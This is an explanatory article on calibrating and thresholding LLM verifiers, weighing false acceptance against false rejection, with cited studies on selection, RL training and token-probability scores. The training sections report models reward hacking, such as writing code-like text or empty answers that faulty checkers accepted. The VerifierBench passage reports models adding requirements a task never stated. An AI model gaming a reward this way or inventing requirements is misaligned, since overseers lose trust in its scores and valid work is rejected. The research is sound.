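# Calibrating and Thresholding LLM Verifiers: Trading False Acceptance Against False Rejection

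## The two errors of a verifier and what a threshold does

A verifier is a language model that receives a problem and a proposed solution and returns a verdict on whether the solution is correct. Many papers call it a judge or a validator. Developers use verifiers when no answer key exists or human grading costs too much. They use them to filter a model's candidate answers, to grade one model's work with another, and to supply the reward when training a model.

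A verifier can accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one. Many verifiers can also give each solution a score, which is higher when the verifier rates the solution as more likely to be correct. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the lowest score at which a solution is accepted. Raising the threshold accepts fewer wrong solutions but rejects more correct ones. Calibration is the related task of making scores match how often solutions are correct, so that about 80% of the solutions scored 0.8 are correct.

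### Verdict against truth

Suppose a proof needs a lower bound on x − y. It correctly establishes that x is at least 5 and y is at least 3, then concludes that x − y is at least 2. This step looks like ordinary algebra, but it is false, since x = 5 and y = 10 satisfy both bounds and x − y is then −5. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking advanced mathematics step by step, counts a whole solution as wrong if any step is incorrect. Under that rule, a verifier that accepts this proof has made a false acceptance, even if every other line is correct.

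Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, show GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accepting an Olympiad proof that combines inequalities invalidly. The model repeated the flawed reasoning in its own check. On another proof, it made up the missing justification and did not flag the gap. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes a completeness check that made both errors. It passed ten solutions that left out an important step, and it wrongly rejected two others because they used the same kind of argument several times.

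| | Solution is valid | Solution is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| Verifier rejects | false rejection | correct rejection |

Each error rate is a share of one column of this table. The false acceptance rate is the share of invalid solutions that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of valid solutions that it rejects. Papers often report the complements of these rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid solutions accepted, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid solutions rejected.

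Precision runs along the top row. It is the share of accepted solutions that are valid, and it depends on the base rate b, the share of valid solutions among everything submitted:

precision = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × (1 − TNR))

The same verdicts can yield different error rates in different papers, because papers differ in which result they call positive and in what they count as a valid solution. Naik and colleagues treat a detected flaw as the positive result, so their "false negative" is a flawed proof that the verifier accepted. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, count a response as correct when its final answer matches the known one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, point out that accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false acceptance if the goal is valid reasoning.

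### How accuracy hides a lean towards acceptance

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured both rates on feedback for beginners' code, a task with many possible right answers. Fourteen language models each wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. The same fourteen models then classed every feedback item as valid or invalid. Their prompt for this step included a worked example and an instruction to analyse the code before deciding.

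Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the fourteen models. They counted an item as valid if it found a real problem, proposed a fix, or just improved the style or explained the code. They counted it as invalid if it was wrong or referred to code that the student's program did not contain. Labelling five of the six sets took about 200 person-hours (the labels for the sixth already existed). The six sets contain just under 6,000 items, of which 453 (roughly 7.5%) are invalid.

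Most validators had a true positive rate above 96% and a true negative rate below 25%, a pattern Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true negative rate of the fourteen (53.5%) and the lowest true positive rate (83.8%). More than a quarter of the invalid items passed every validator, which limits how much pooling their votes can help, although letting a small minority of validators veto an item did help.

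Overall accuracy hides most of this. If a validator with a true positive rate of 96% and a true negative rate of 25% checks 1,000 outputs, 75 of them invalid, it accepts 888 of the 925 valid outputs and rejects about 19 of the invalid ones. It is right about 91% of the time, yet it accepts about 56 of the 75 invalid outputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates would stop 40 of the 75 but reject 150 valid outputs, for an accuracy of only about 82%. Choosing by accuracy would therefore favor a validator that accepts everything, which would score 92.5%.

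Precision looks healthy too, as long as nearly everything submitted is valid. The picture changes when the same two error rates meet a different base rate:

| Base rate | Valid accepted, per 1,000 | Invalid accepted, per 1,000 | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 888 | 56 | 94% | 91% |
| 50% | 480 | 375 | 56% | 61% |
| 10% | 96 | 675 | 12% | 32% |

At a base rate of 10%, an accepted solution has about a 12% chance of being valid, so the verdict adds almost no information. Low base rates occur in scientific discovery, the setting of *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026). Accuracy is misleading in the other direction at a 10% base rate, since a verifier that rejects everything scores 90%.

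The table assumes that a verifier's error rates stay the same when the base rate changes, but often they don't. Zhou and colleagues paired 15 verifiers with 15 generators, the models that write the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from weak generators contain contradictions, while those from strong generators read well because they carry an early mistake forward consistently.

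False rejections instead become more common as problems get harder. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same experiments, verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Zhou and colleagues trace part of this to verifiers working out their own answers for comparison, because those answers are more often wrong on hard problems. The cause of a low base rate therefore matters, since hard problems lead to more false rejections, while a weak generator makes errors that are easier to catch.

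### Verifiers that lean towards rejection

As in the student-code study, most published figures show model-based verifiers accepting wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), a verifier based on Llama-3.1-70B accepted all 385 correct solutions to those problems and 100 of the 115 wrong ones. *CLUE* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rejected 34.4% of one small model's wrong solutions to the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

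Not all verifiers lean toward false acceptance. Gupta and Joshi's counterexample is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics that accepted 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The measurement comes from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which used 747 correct and 747 corrupted answers to school-level word problems and also estimated the error rates of two other reward models.

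| Verifier | Material | False acceptance | False rejection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 14 validators | feedback on student code | above 75% | below 4% | Jain and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | feedback on student code | 46.5% | 16.2% | Jain and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MATH-500 | 87.0% | 0% | *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* |
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | Gupta and Joshi |
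| RM-Mistral-7B | programming problems | 53% | 23.3% | *Noise-corrected GRPO* |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | word problems | 21.6% | 32.4% | *Noise-corrected GRPO* |
| AceMath-7B-RM | word problems | 2.0% | 39.2% | *Noise-corrected GRPO* |

The AceMath figures have two limitations. The wrong answers were correct ones with altered numbers, which may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. AceMath-7B-RM also outputs a continuous score, which the experimenters converted to accept or reject using a threshold, so its 39.2% depends on both the model and the threshold. A lower threshold would have rejected fewer correct answers and, if low enough, accepted more wrong ones.

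Recent evidence suggests that checking programs written by LLMs, a related kind of verifier, lean towards rejection. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write such programs for 222 agent tasks and ran them on 4,993 hidden test cases. All 19 models' programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Programs by GPT-6-astra, the highest scorer in the main comparison, accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. Most of the false rejections they analysed came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, often because the model had added a requirement that the task didn't state. These programs return only pass or fail, so there is no threshold to loosen. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker leans towards false acceptance or false rejection depends more on what it tests and who built it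 than on the family it belongs to. Anyone deploying a verifier therefore needs to measure both error rates on the material it will check.

### From a fixed lean to a choice

A verifier that returns only a verdict has one fixed pair of error rates. Rewording its instructions can change them, but the effect is hard to predict. Naik and colleagues tried three published grading prompts on the same proofs. One that demands strict step-by-step evaluation made the models more likely to reject correct proofs, and it lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, by up to 27.3 points. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) told Qwen3.5-9B to accept a trivia answer only if it "is fully correct and you are certain of it", which had almost no effect. False rejections rose from 8.9% to 10.4%, and the model still accepted 68% of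 all answers.

A threshold gives much finer control. Yue and Vance also used the probability that the same model assigned to "Yes" as a score, accepting an answer only when its score exceeded a chosen value. The answers came from a smaller model that was right 65% of the time. The precision column below follows from that base rate and the two error rates.

| Threshold | False acceptance | False rejection | Precision |
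|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 33% | 10% | 84% |
| 0.881 | 6% | 25% | 96% |
| 0.974 | 2% | 47% | 98% |

Each row is an operating point, which is a threshold and the two error rates it produces. Plotting these pairs of error rates for all thresholds gives the ROC curve. Only the threshold differs between rows, so a user can make the verifier more lenient or stricter without retraining it or changing the prompt.

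The tradeoff between the two errors changes as the threshold rises. Raising it from 0.500 to 0.881 lowers false acceptance by 27 points and raises false rejection by 15. Raising it further to 0.974 lowers false acceptance by only 4 more points and raises false rejection by another 22. Whether that last step is worth taking depends on how much harm each error does, which can't be determined from the scores.

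### Ranking and calibration

Ranking solutions well and giving accurate probabilities are separate properties of a score. A score ranks well if valid solutions tend to get higher scores than invalid ones. Suppose two valid solutions score 0.99 and 0.97 and two invalid ones score 0.95 and 0.90. A threshold of 0.96 sorts all four correctly. But the scores are far too high as probabilities, because they average about 0.95 and only half the solutions are valid. A user who left the threshold at 0.5 would accept all four and might conclude that the verifier was useless.

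A verifier is calibrated when its scores match the observed frequency of valid solutions. If half the solutions in a batch are valid, a verifier that gives every solution 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help in choosing among them because any threshold accepts or rejects the whole batch.

Stretching or squeezing the scale of a verifier's scores without reordering the solutions changes its calibration but not its ranking. The same pairs of error rates are still available, but at different thresholds. A threshold therefore does not carry over from one verifier to another. To accept a little over a third of the same trivia answers, Yue and Vance had to set the threshold at 0.998 for Google's Gemma-4 and 0.840 for OLMo-2, another open model. The resulting error rates were close, with false acceptance at 1% and 2% and false rejection at 43% and 48%, respectively. Using the 0.840 threshold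 with Gemma-4 would make it much more lenient than intended.

Developers can correct poor calibration with labelled examples, by mapping the scores to observed frequencies or simply by choosing the threshold on those examples. Poor ranking is harder to overcome, because if a coherent wrong solution scores higher than a clumsy right one, every threshold that accepts the right one also accepts the wrong one.

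## Deciding which error costs more

Choosing a threshold requires deciding how bad a false acceptance is compared with a false rejection. One way is to give each type of error a weight and choose the threshold that minimizes the weighted total. Another is to set a limit on how often one error occurs and then make the other as rare as possible.

### Pricing both errors

Let C_FA be the cost of accepting an invalid solution, C_FR the cost of rejecting a valid one, and p the probability that the solution at hand is valid. Correct verdicts cost nothing. Accepting the solution then costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average, and rejecting it costs p × C_FR. Accepting is at least as cheap when

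(1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_FR

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

The acceptance threshold depends only on how bad a false acceptance is relative to a false rejection. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. If only 70% of the solutions scored 0.9 are valid, accepting 100 of them lets through 30 invalid ones and costs 270 units, while rejecting all 100 would cost 70. A change in the base rate can also make the scores miscalibrated. A score of 0.9 that was accurate when half the solutions were valid corresponds to a probability of only 0.5 when a tenth are valid, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same.

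Someone who has measured error rates but lacks calibrated scores can compare operating points directly. With base rate b, the average cost per solution is

b × (false rejection rate) × C_FR + (1 − b) × (false acceptance rate) × C_FA

The table applies this to the trivia answers in Yue and Vance's experiment, 65% of which were right. A false rejection costs one unit.

| Threshold | Cost per 100 answers, equal costs | False acceptance 9 times as costly | False acceptance 20 times as costly |
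|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 18 | 110 | 238 |
| 0.881 | 18 | 35 | 58 |
| 0.974 | 31 | 37 | 45 |

Raising the threshold from 0.881 to 0.974 is worthwhile once a false acceptance costs about ten times as much as a false rejection. That ratio depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10% of the answers were right and the error rates stayed the same, the stricter threshold would be better even with equal costs, because there would be many more wrong answers to reject.

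### Capping one error

Some errors are hard to price. Nobody can say in advance what a rejected proof of an open conjecture would have been worth. The Neyman-Pearson approach, which takes its name from two statisticians, asks only for a limit on the error that the user can't tolerate. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* applies it to scientific discovery, where valid solutions are rare and losing one is the main worry:

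maximise the true negative rate, subject to a false rejection rate of at most τ

With τ at 5%, at least 95% of valid solutions reach the experts. If false acceptance is the intolerable error, τ caps the false acceptance rate instead, and the goal is to minimize false rejections.

The user picks the strictest threshold that still accepts 95% of known valid solutions, although a small sample can misplace it. The score must rank solutions well but needn't be calibrated. The base rate doesn't affect the choice, since only valid solutions determine the threshold. AUROC is a poor guide here because it averages over all thresholds, including those that reject more than 5% of valid solutions.

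Sometimes no useful operating point meets the limit. On problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-120B rejected more than 10% of valid solutions when judging each solution once. Meeting a 5% limit on false rejections would have required passing every solution on to the experts.

The limit fixes how many valid solutions survive, and the true negative rate then determines how much the experts have to read. Suppose 1,000 candidates arrive and 5% are valid. A verifier with a 5% false rejection rate passes on 47.5 of the 50 valid ones, on average. If its true negative rate is 40%, it also passes on 570 of the 950 invalid ones, so the experts read 617.5 candidates to find 47.5 valid solutions, or 13 for each. In general, the number of candidates read per valid solution found is

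1 + (1 − b) × (1 − TNR) / (b × (1 − FRR))

where FRR is the false rejection rate. This is also 1 divided by the precision.

| True negative rate | Candidates read per valid solution found |
|---|---|
| No verifier | 20 |
| 40% | 13 |
| 70% | 7 |
| 90% | 3 |

Every row with a verifier assumes a 5% base rate and 5% false rejection. Moving the threshold can't take a verifier from 40% to 70% while its false rejection rate stays at 5%. That takes a better verifier, such as the paper's OSVerify, which searches for possible errors and then checks each one separately.

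A verifier can have a low review load and still reject many valid solutions, so the load is only informative alongside the false rejection rate. For example, rejecting 95% of invalid solutions and half of the valid ones brings the load down to about 3 but loses half the discoveries.

### Screening, releasing and training

When experts read everything that passes, the threshold should be lenient, because a false acceptance takes some of their time, while a false rejection may lose a discovery for good. A system that releases answers with no further check needs a strict threshold, because a false acceptance reaches the user, while a false rejection usually leads only to another attempt or an admission that there is no answer. If the system keeps sampling until something passes, false acceptances limit its accuracy no matter how much compute it uses, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026)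 notes.

Training is different again, because the result doesn't depend on any single verdict. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) tested the same faulty verifier for selecting answers and as a training reward. It was an exact grader for school-level word problems, with 10% of its verdicts flipped at random. When the task was to pick one answer from 32 samples by a small OLMo-2 model, picking at random gave 20.9% accuracy, the exact grader gave 77.2%, and the faulty one gave 53.1%, which is 57% of the possible gain. As a training reward, the faulty grader preserved 91% of the gain in one run and 106% in another, so there was no measurable loss.

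Selection suffers because wrong answers can far outnumber right ones. If one sample in 32 is right, a verifier that randomly flips 10% of its verdicts will accept about three wrong answers and at most one right one. Training averages over many verdicts, so random flips largely cancel out. But real verifiers tend to repeat the same mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove.

### Which error does more harm in training

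In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the model being trained writes a group of solutions to each problem, and the verifier gives each one a reward, typically 1 or 0. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, subtracts the group's average from each reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and makes the above-average solutions more likely. If every solution in a group gets the same reward, the group provides no training signal.

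Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that when a verifier's errors are random, the model improves if J, the true positive rate minus the false acceptance rate, is positive and gets worse if J is negative. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with two verifiers that both had a J of 0.3. One verifier rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones, and the model trained with it solved 16.0% of validation problems. The other accepted 70% of wrong programs and rejected no correct ones, and the model trained with it solved 14.6%. The model solved about 12.8% before training and 20.8% after training without verifier errors.

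Their theory seems to contradict this, since it predicts faster progress late in training when there are no false rejections, but the experiment did not reach that stage. In their equations, the push towards correct solutions is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. When most solutions are wrong, a verifier that only makes false rejections gives few rewards, so the standard deviation is small and each reward has a large effect. For two mirror-image verifiers like these, the equations make false acceptance the worse error on problems the model solves less than half the time, and false rejection the worse error on problems it solves more often than that.

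*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a similar but smaller difference. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks after clean training, 47.8% with 10% false rejections and 46.8% with 10% false acceptances.

The gap widens when errors follow a pattern the model can learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on decimal arithmetic and planted specific faults in an exact checker. False rejections mostly caused delays. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving.

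False acceptances did lasting damage. A checker that accepted near misses was accepting almost everything by about step 50, and learning stalled. Another checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write code-like text ending in an arbitrary number, and according to Gupta and Joshi's figures, its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. The initial rate of false acceptances didn't predict the harm. Results got worse when Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses by limiting it to one side of the right answer.

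During training, one false acceptance can teach the model to produce more wrong answers that the verifier accepts. This is a problem for the rule for weighing the two errors, which assumes that each false acceptance does a fixed amount of harm. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) ties false acceptances more directly than false rejections to reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without doing the task.

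The planted faults were artificial, but language-model judges have failed in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. False acceptances do not always cause collapse. Gupta and Joshi also report that the faulty unit tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged.

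*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that false rejections matter. Of 226,000 answers that a rule-based mathematics checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct, often with wording or notation that differed from the answer key. Early in training, the checker rejected every solution to 50% of problems, although only about 35% had no correct solution. The model learned nothing from the other 15% or so. Having a small language model recheck the rejections raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another.

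Those averages overstate the general benefit. Nearly all of the first model's gain came from a 10-point rise in accuracy on a benchmark that the researchers had built from hard-to-check answers. Its average on the other three benchmarks rose by about 0.2 points. The researchers had also chosen training problems on which the rule checker was known to make false rejections. The result shows that heavy false rejection is worth repairing, but not that it is worse than false acceptance.

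False rejections can do lasting harm when the model can't avoid them. Egashira and colleagues point out that a model can't learn a subject in which the verifier rejects every answer. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) argues that a verifier that rejects correct answers more often in one language will push the model away from the way it formats those answers.

Researchers therefore disagree about how to set a verifier for training. Gupta and Joshi find that some recommend high precision and others the highest J. On the trivia answers, the two recommendations would lead to different thresholds. Precision is highest at 0.974, where J is 0.51, while J peaks at 0.69 with the threshold at 0.881. The evidence above favours precision when the model might learn to trigger false acceptances, and J when errors are close to random.

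The survey's advice on precision comes from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, but their experiments can't settle whether it is right. They applied each error to a whole group of solutions at once. Rejecting all the correct solutions in a group gives every solution a 0, and accepting all the wrong ones gives every solution a 1, so either way the model learns nothing from the group. They acknowledge that this design can't separate the effects of the two errors. They also trained Qwen3-8B with two language-model verifiers, both of which accepted over 90% of correct programs. Training with the less precise verifier led to a best score of 0.704, against 0.871 with the other. This result fits the advice, but it comes from one run per verifier, and the verifiers also differed in other ways.

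*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that does not reward accepted solutions. The method makes rejected solutions less likely and uses acceptances only to decide how strongly to do so. Across five benchmarks in code, logic and mathematics, Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 52.9% of problems at least once in 16 tries, compared with 48.9% when trained with GRPO. Most of those benchmarks used program tests or fixed rules, whose rejections are always right. On the one benchmark where the model checked its own solutions, about 96% of its rejections were right, but it caught only about one wrong solution in eight. On that benchmark, the method scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO with Qwen3-4B and 0.5 points lower with the larger Qwen3-8B.

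## Reading a score from the verifier's answer tokens

Applying a threshold requires a numeric score, but the verifier's verdict is a word. Language models generate text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and before choosing each token they compute a probability for every token in their vocabulary. When the next token is the verdict, the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" show how close the decision was.

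### From a verdict to a number

The developer writes a prompt that contains the problem and the proposed solution and ends with a question such as "Is this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." The model processes the prompt once, and the developer reads the probabilities for the next token. In an invented example, they might look like this:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.62 |
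| "yes" | 0.06 |
| "Yes" after a space | 0.04 |
| "No" | 0.17 |
| "no" | 0.01 |
| all other tokens | 0.10 |

Several tokens can express the same verdict, because a change of capital letter or a leading space makes a different token. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes, do the same for no, and normalise over the two:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

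In the example, P(yes) is 0.72 and P(no) is 0.18, so the score is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. An equivalent measure is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of P(yes) / P(no), which here is ln 4, or about 1.39. Log-odds rank the solutions in the same order as the scores but make differences near the ends of the scale easier to see. For example, scores of 0.999 and 0.9999 have log-odds of 6.9 and 9.2.

Normalising discards the 0.10 that went to other tokens. That does little harm when the leftover is small. In *Score × Decoder*, Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026) checked that it was small before relying on the ratio. They ended their prompt with "### Verdict:" and used a tick and a cross as the two answers, whose probabilities added up to nearly 1.

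When the leftover is large, different formulas can rank solutions differently. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of how models judge the ordinary meaning of words, subtracts one probability from the other instead of dividing. Suppose a second solution has a P(yes) of 0.36, a P(no) of 0.04 and a leftover of 0.60. Its normalised score is 0.90, higher than the first solution's 0.80, but its difference is only 0.32, against 0.54 for the first. A leftover that large usually means the model was about to write something other than a verdict, and the remedy is a better prompt.

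The leftover probability can even make a rejection score higher than an acceptance. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a graded reward from a verifier that answers 1 or 0. The reward is the probability of 1 if the verifier answers 1, and one minus the probability of 0 if it answers 0. With the probabilities in the table, an acceptance would earn 0.72 and a rejection 0.82. The problem disappears when the two probabilities add up to 1.

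Many commercial interfaces return only the most likely tokens, often the top 20, so one of the two answers may be missing. In that case, *MoVa* (2025), which classifies moral values in text, gives the listed answer a probability of 1. *ReGround* (2026), which matches reviewers' comments to passages in papers, uses the probability of the token that the model wrote. Computing a bound is more careful, and it is possible because the missing token can't be more likely than the last one on the list. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.97 and the twentieth token has 0.0001, the score is at least about 0.9999.

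A score of 0.5, where yes and no are equally likely, may not be a sensible threshold. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) used this kind of score, with a threshold of 0.5, to decide whether a system should act. A Llama model's scores on the test cases ranged from 0.119 to 0.321, so the system never acted.

### Origins and ranking quality

The method goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). They had Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions, then showed each model its own answer and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False, calling the probability of (A) P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, most scores were close to 50%. Adding examples mainly made the probabilities more accurate and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones.

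Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them helped on short questions, but less on code and mathematics. Answers from smaller models were also easier for models of every size to judge. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues later found that weak generators' errors are easier to catch.

Gulati and Wunder recently measured how well the score ranks solutions. They had three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters solve problems from GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems), then judge their own answers. They measured ranking by AUROC, the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half.

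| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 0.848 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.848 | 0.822 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.697 | 0.696 |

Random guessing would get 0.5, so the scores are informative, though Llama's are much less so. Reducing each score to accept or reject would discard most of the ranking, because all accepted answers would tie with one another, as would all rejected ones.

The answer tokens don't capture everything the model has computed. Gulati and Wunder also trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations at the point where it gives its verdict. They then measured what share of the wrong answers a reviewer would find by checking the lowest-scoring 5% of answers. For Gemma on GSM8K, the reviewer would find 26.3% of the errors using the token score and 48.7% using the probe. The probe did better in all six combinations of model and dataset,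 though in one by only 1.3 percentage points.

A probe needs open weights and labelled answers, and it may not work as well on a new dataset. When Gulati and Wunder trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, the token score ranked answers better than the probe in five of six cases. The datasets also differed in numerical precision and in the length allowed for answers, so the different problems may not fully explain this result. The token score is the safer choice for someone without labelled answers from their own task.

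### Rating scales

A verifier can also rate a solution on a scale, for example from 1 to 5. Many developers keep only the rating that the model writes, which leads to frequent ties. Suppose one solution has a 70% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 4, while another has a 55% chance of a 5, a 40% chance of a 4 and a 5% chance of a 3. The most likely rating is 5 for both. Weighting each rating by its probability separates them, at 4.7 and 4.5:

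expected score = Σ (probability of the rating × value of the rating)

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of long tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the task and the full records of two attempts, analysed them, and rated each attempt on a 20-level scale. The levels were letters so that the experimenters could read the probability of each one. They could then average the expected scores over repeated evaluations and over separate criteria, such as whether the attempt met the task's requirements and whether its logs showed errors.

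When the verifier gave ordinary whole-number ratings, 27% of comparisons ended in a tie, but the expected score produced none. Using 200 sampled attempts, Kwok and colleagues measured pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher than the failed one. Accuracy rose from 73.1% at the coarsest setting to 77.5% with 20 levels. The higher figure seems to depend on averaging 16 evaluations, because a single evaluation reached 74.7%.

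One pair of attempts at speeding up a database query shows where the gain comes from. Both made the query faster, but only one included a proper check that the output was unchanged. Kwok and colleagues compared the two attempts 100 times.

| Scoring | Right attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number rating, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
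| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The whole-number ratings put the right attempt higher 12 times, tied 88 times, and never put the wrong attempt higher. Settling the ties by coin toss would have raised the number of correct picks from 12 to about 56, so the expected score's 69 and 77 are real improvements, though smaller than a comparison with 12 suggests.

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a verifier ranks attempts at the same task, but a verifier can rank them correctly and still accept or reject the wrong ones. Suppose the correct and incorrect attempts score 0.60 and 0.40 on a hard task, and 0.95 and 0.80 on an easy one. Both pairs are in the right order, but any single threshold that accepts the correct attempt at 0.60 also accepts the incorrect one at 0.80. The prompt also contained both attempts, so each attempt's score may depend on the other attempt.

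### Asking for a stated confidence

A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. The model states a number as ordinary text, so this method works even with models that don't expose their token probabilities. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) uses both approaches. One prompt asks for a probability between 0 and 1. The other allows only "Yes" or "No", and the score comes from the token probabilities.

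The weakness of having a model output its confidence as a number is that it tends to repeat the same few values. If a verifier only outputs 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, every threshold up to 0.90 accepts everything. A higher threshold can accept only the answers scored 0.95 or 0.99, only those scored 0.99, or none.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, found this pattern in models that check whether the references in scientific papers are real. Their benchmark contains 2,526 entries, some genuine and some with invented or altered details. For eight models, they used the stated confidences on 1,119 entries to find the threshold with the best F1, which combines precision with the share of bad references caught. The best threshold improved F1 by less than 0.35 points over a threshold of 0.5 for seven of the eight models. They attribute this to confidences that are "effectively quantized".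 Even these small gains may be overstated, because they chose the best threshold and measured its gain on the same entries.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, with F1 rising from 63.1% to 71.3%. At the default threshold, it rejected 10% of genuine references and accepted half of the bad ones. Changing the threshold raised the false rejection rate to 34.3%, so a user who wants to avoid false accusations might well prefer the default.

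Adjusting the threshold can be useful even when it barely changes F1, since 0.5 may already be close to the best setting for that measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidences ranked references well, with an AUROC of 0.927, even though moving the threshold improved F1 by only 0.09 points. Someone with a strict limit on one type of error should look at the false acceptance and false rejection rates at each threshold.

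Small models show the same clustering when they rate their own answers. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), models answering from memory gave an average confidence of 91.4 out of 100. Moving the cutoff anywhere between 0 and 80 changed each measure by at most 0.3 points, because few answers had a confidence below 80. Counting the distinct values on a sample of solutions will reveal the problem before anyone tunes a threshold.

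### What goes wrong in practice

Some of the strongest models don't provide token probabilities. Kwok and colleagues give GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as examples. With these models, a developer can instead use the verifier's stated confidence, or sample several verdicts and count the acceptances.

Kwok and colleagues tried a third option, in which GPT-5.5 wrote an analysis of two attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash read it and supplied the token probabilities. With a single evaluation, pairwise accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number ratings. But pairwise accuracy here counts ties as failures, and GPT-5.5's ratings tied in 10.9% of pairs. Breaking those ties at random would raise the ratings' accuracy to about 80.4%, so removing ties could explain the whole gain. The workaround gives a finer score, but these figures don't show that it ranks attempts better.

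Changes in wording are harder to notice, because the output still looks normal when the error rates change. Kim and colleagues tried four versions of their prompt on 150 references. With shorter instructions, GPT-5.1's false rejection rate fell from 58.0% to 21.2%, while its false acceptance rate rose from 8.6% to 28.0%. The ranking of the four models hardly changed between prompts, so a prompt that works for comparing verifiers may still be a poor basis for a fixed threshold. Even text unrelated to the solution can matter. Cheng and colleagues put a countdown from 50 to 1 just before the verdict and found that it gave a small Qwen model better scores than a row of dots did.

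The model behind a commercial interface can also change while the prompt stays the same. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 7.2% of genuine references when Kim and colleagues tested it in May 2026, and 15.4% when they tested it again in September. A threshold therefore applies only to a particular prompt and model version. Rerunning the verifier on a small set of labelled solutions from time to time will show when the threshold is out of date.

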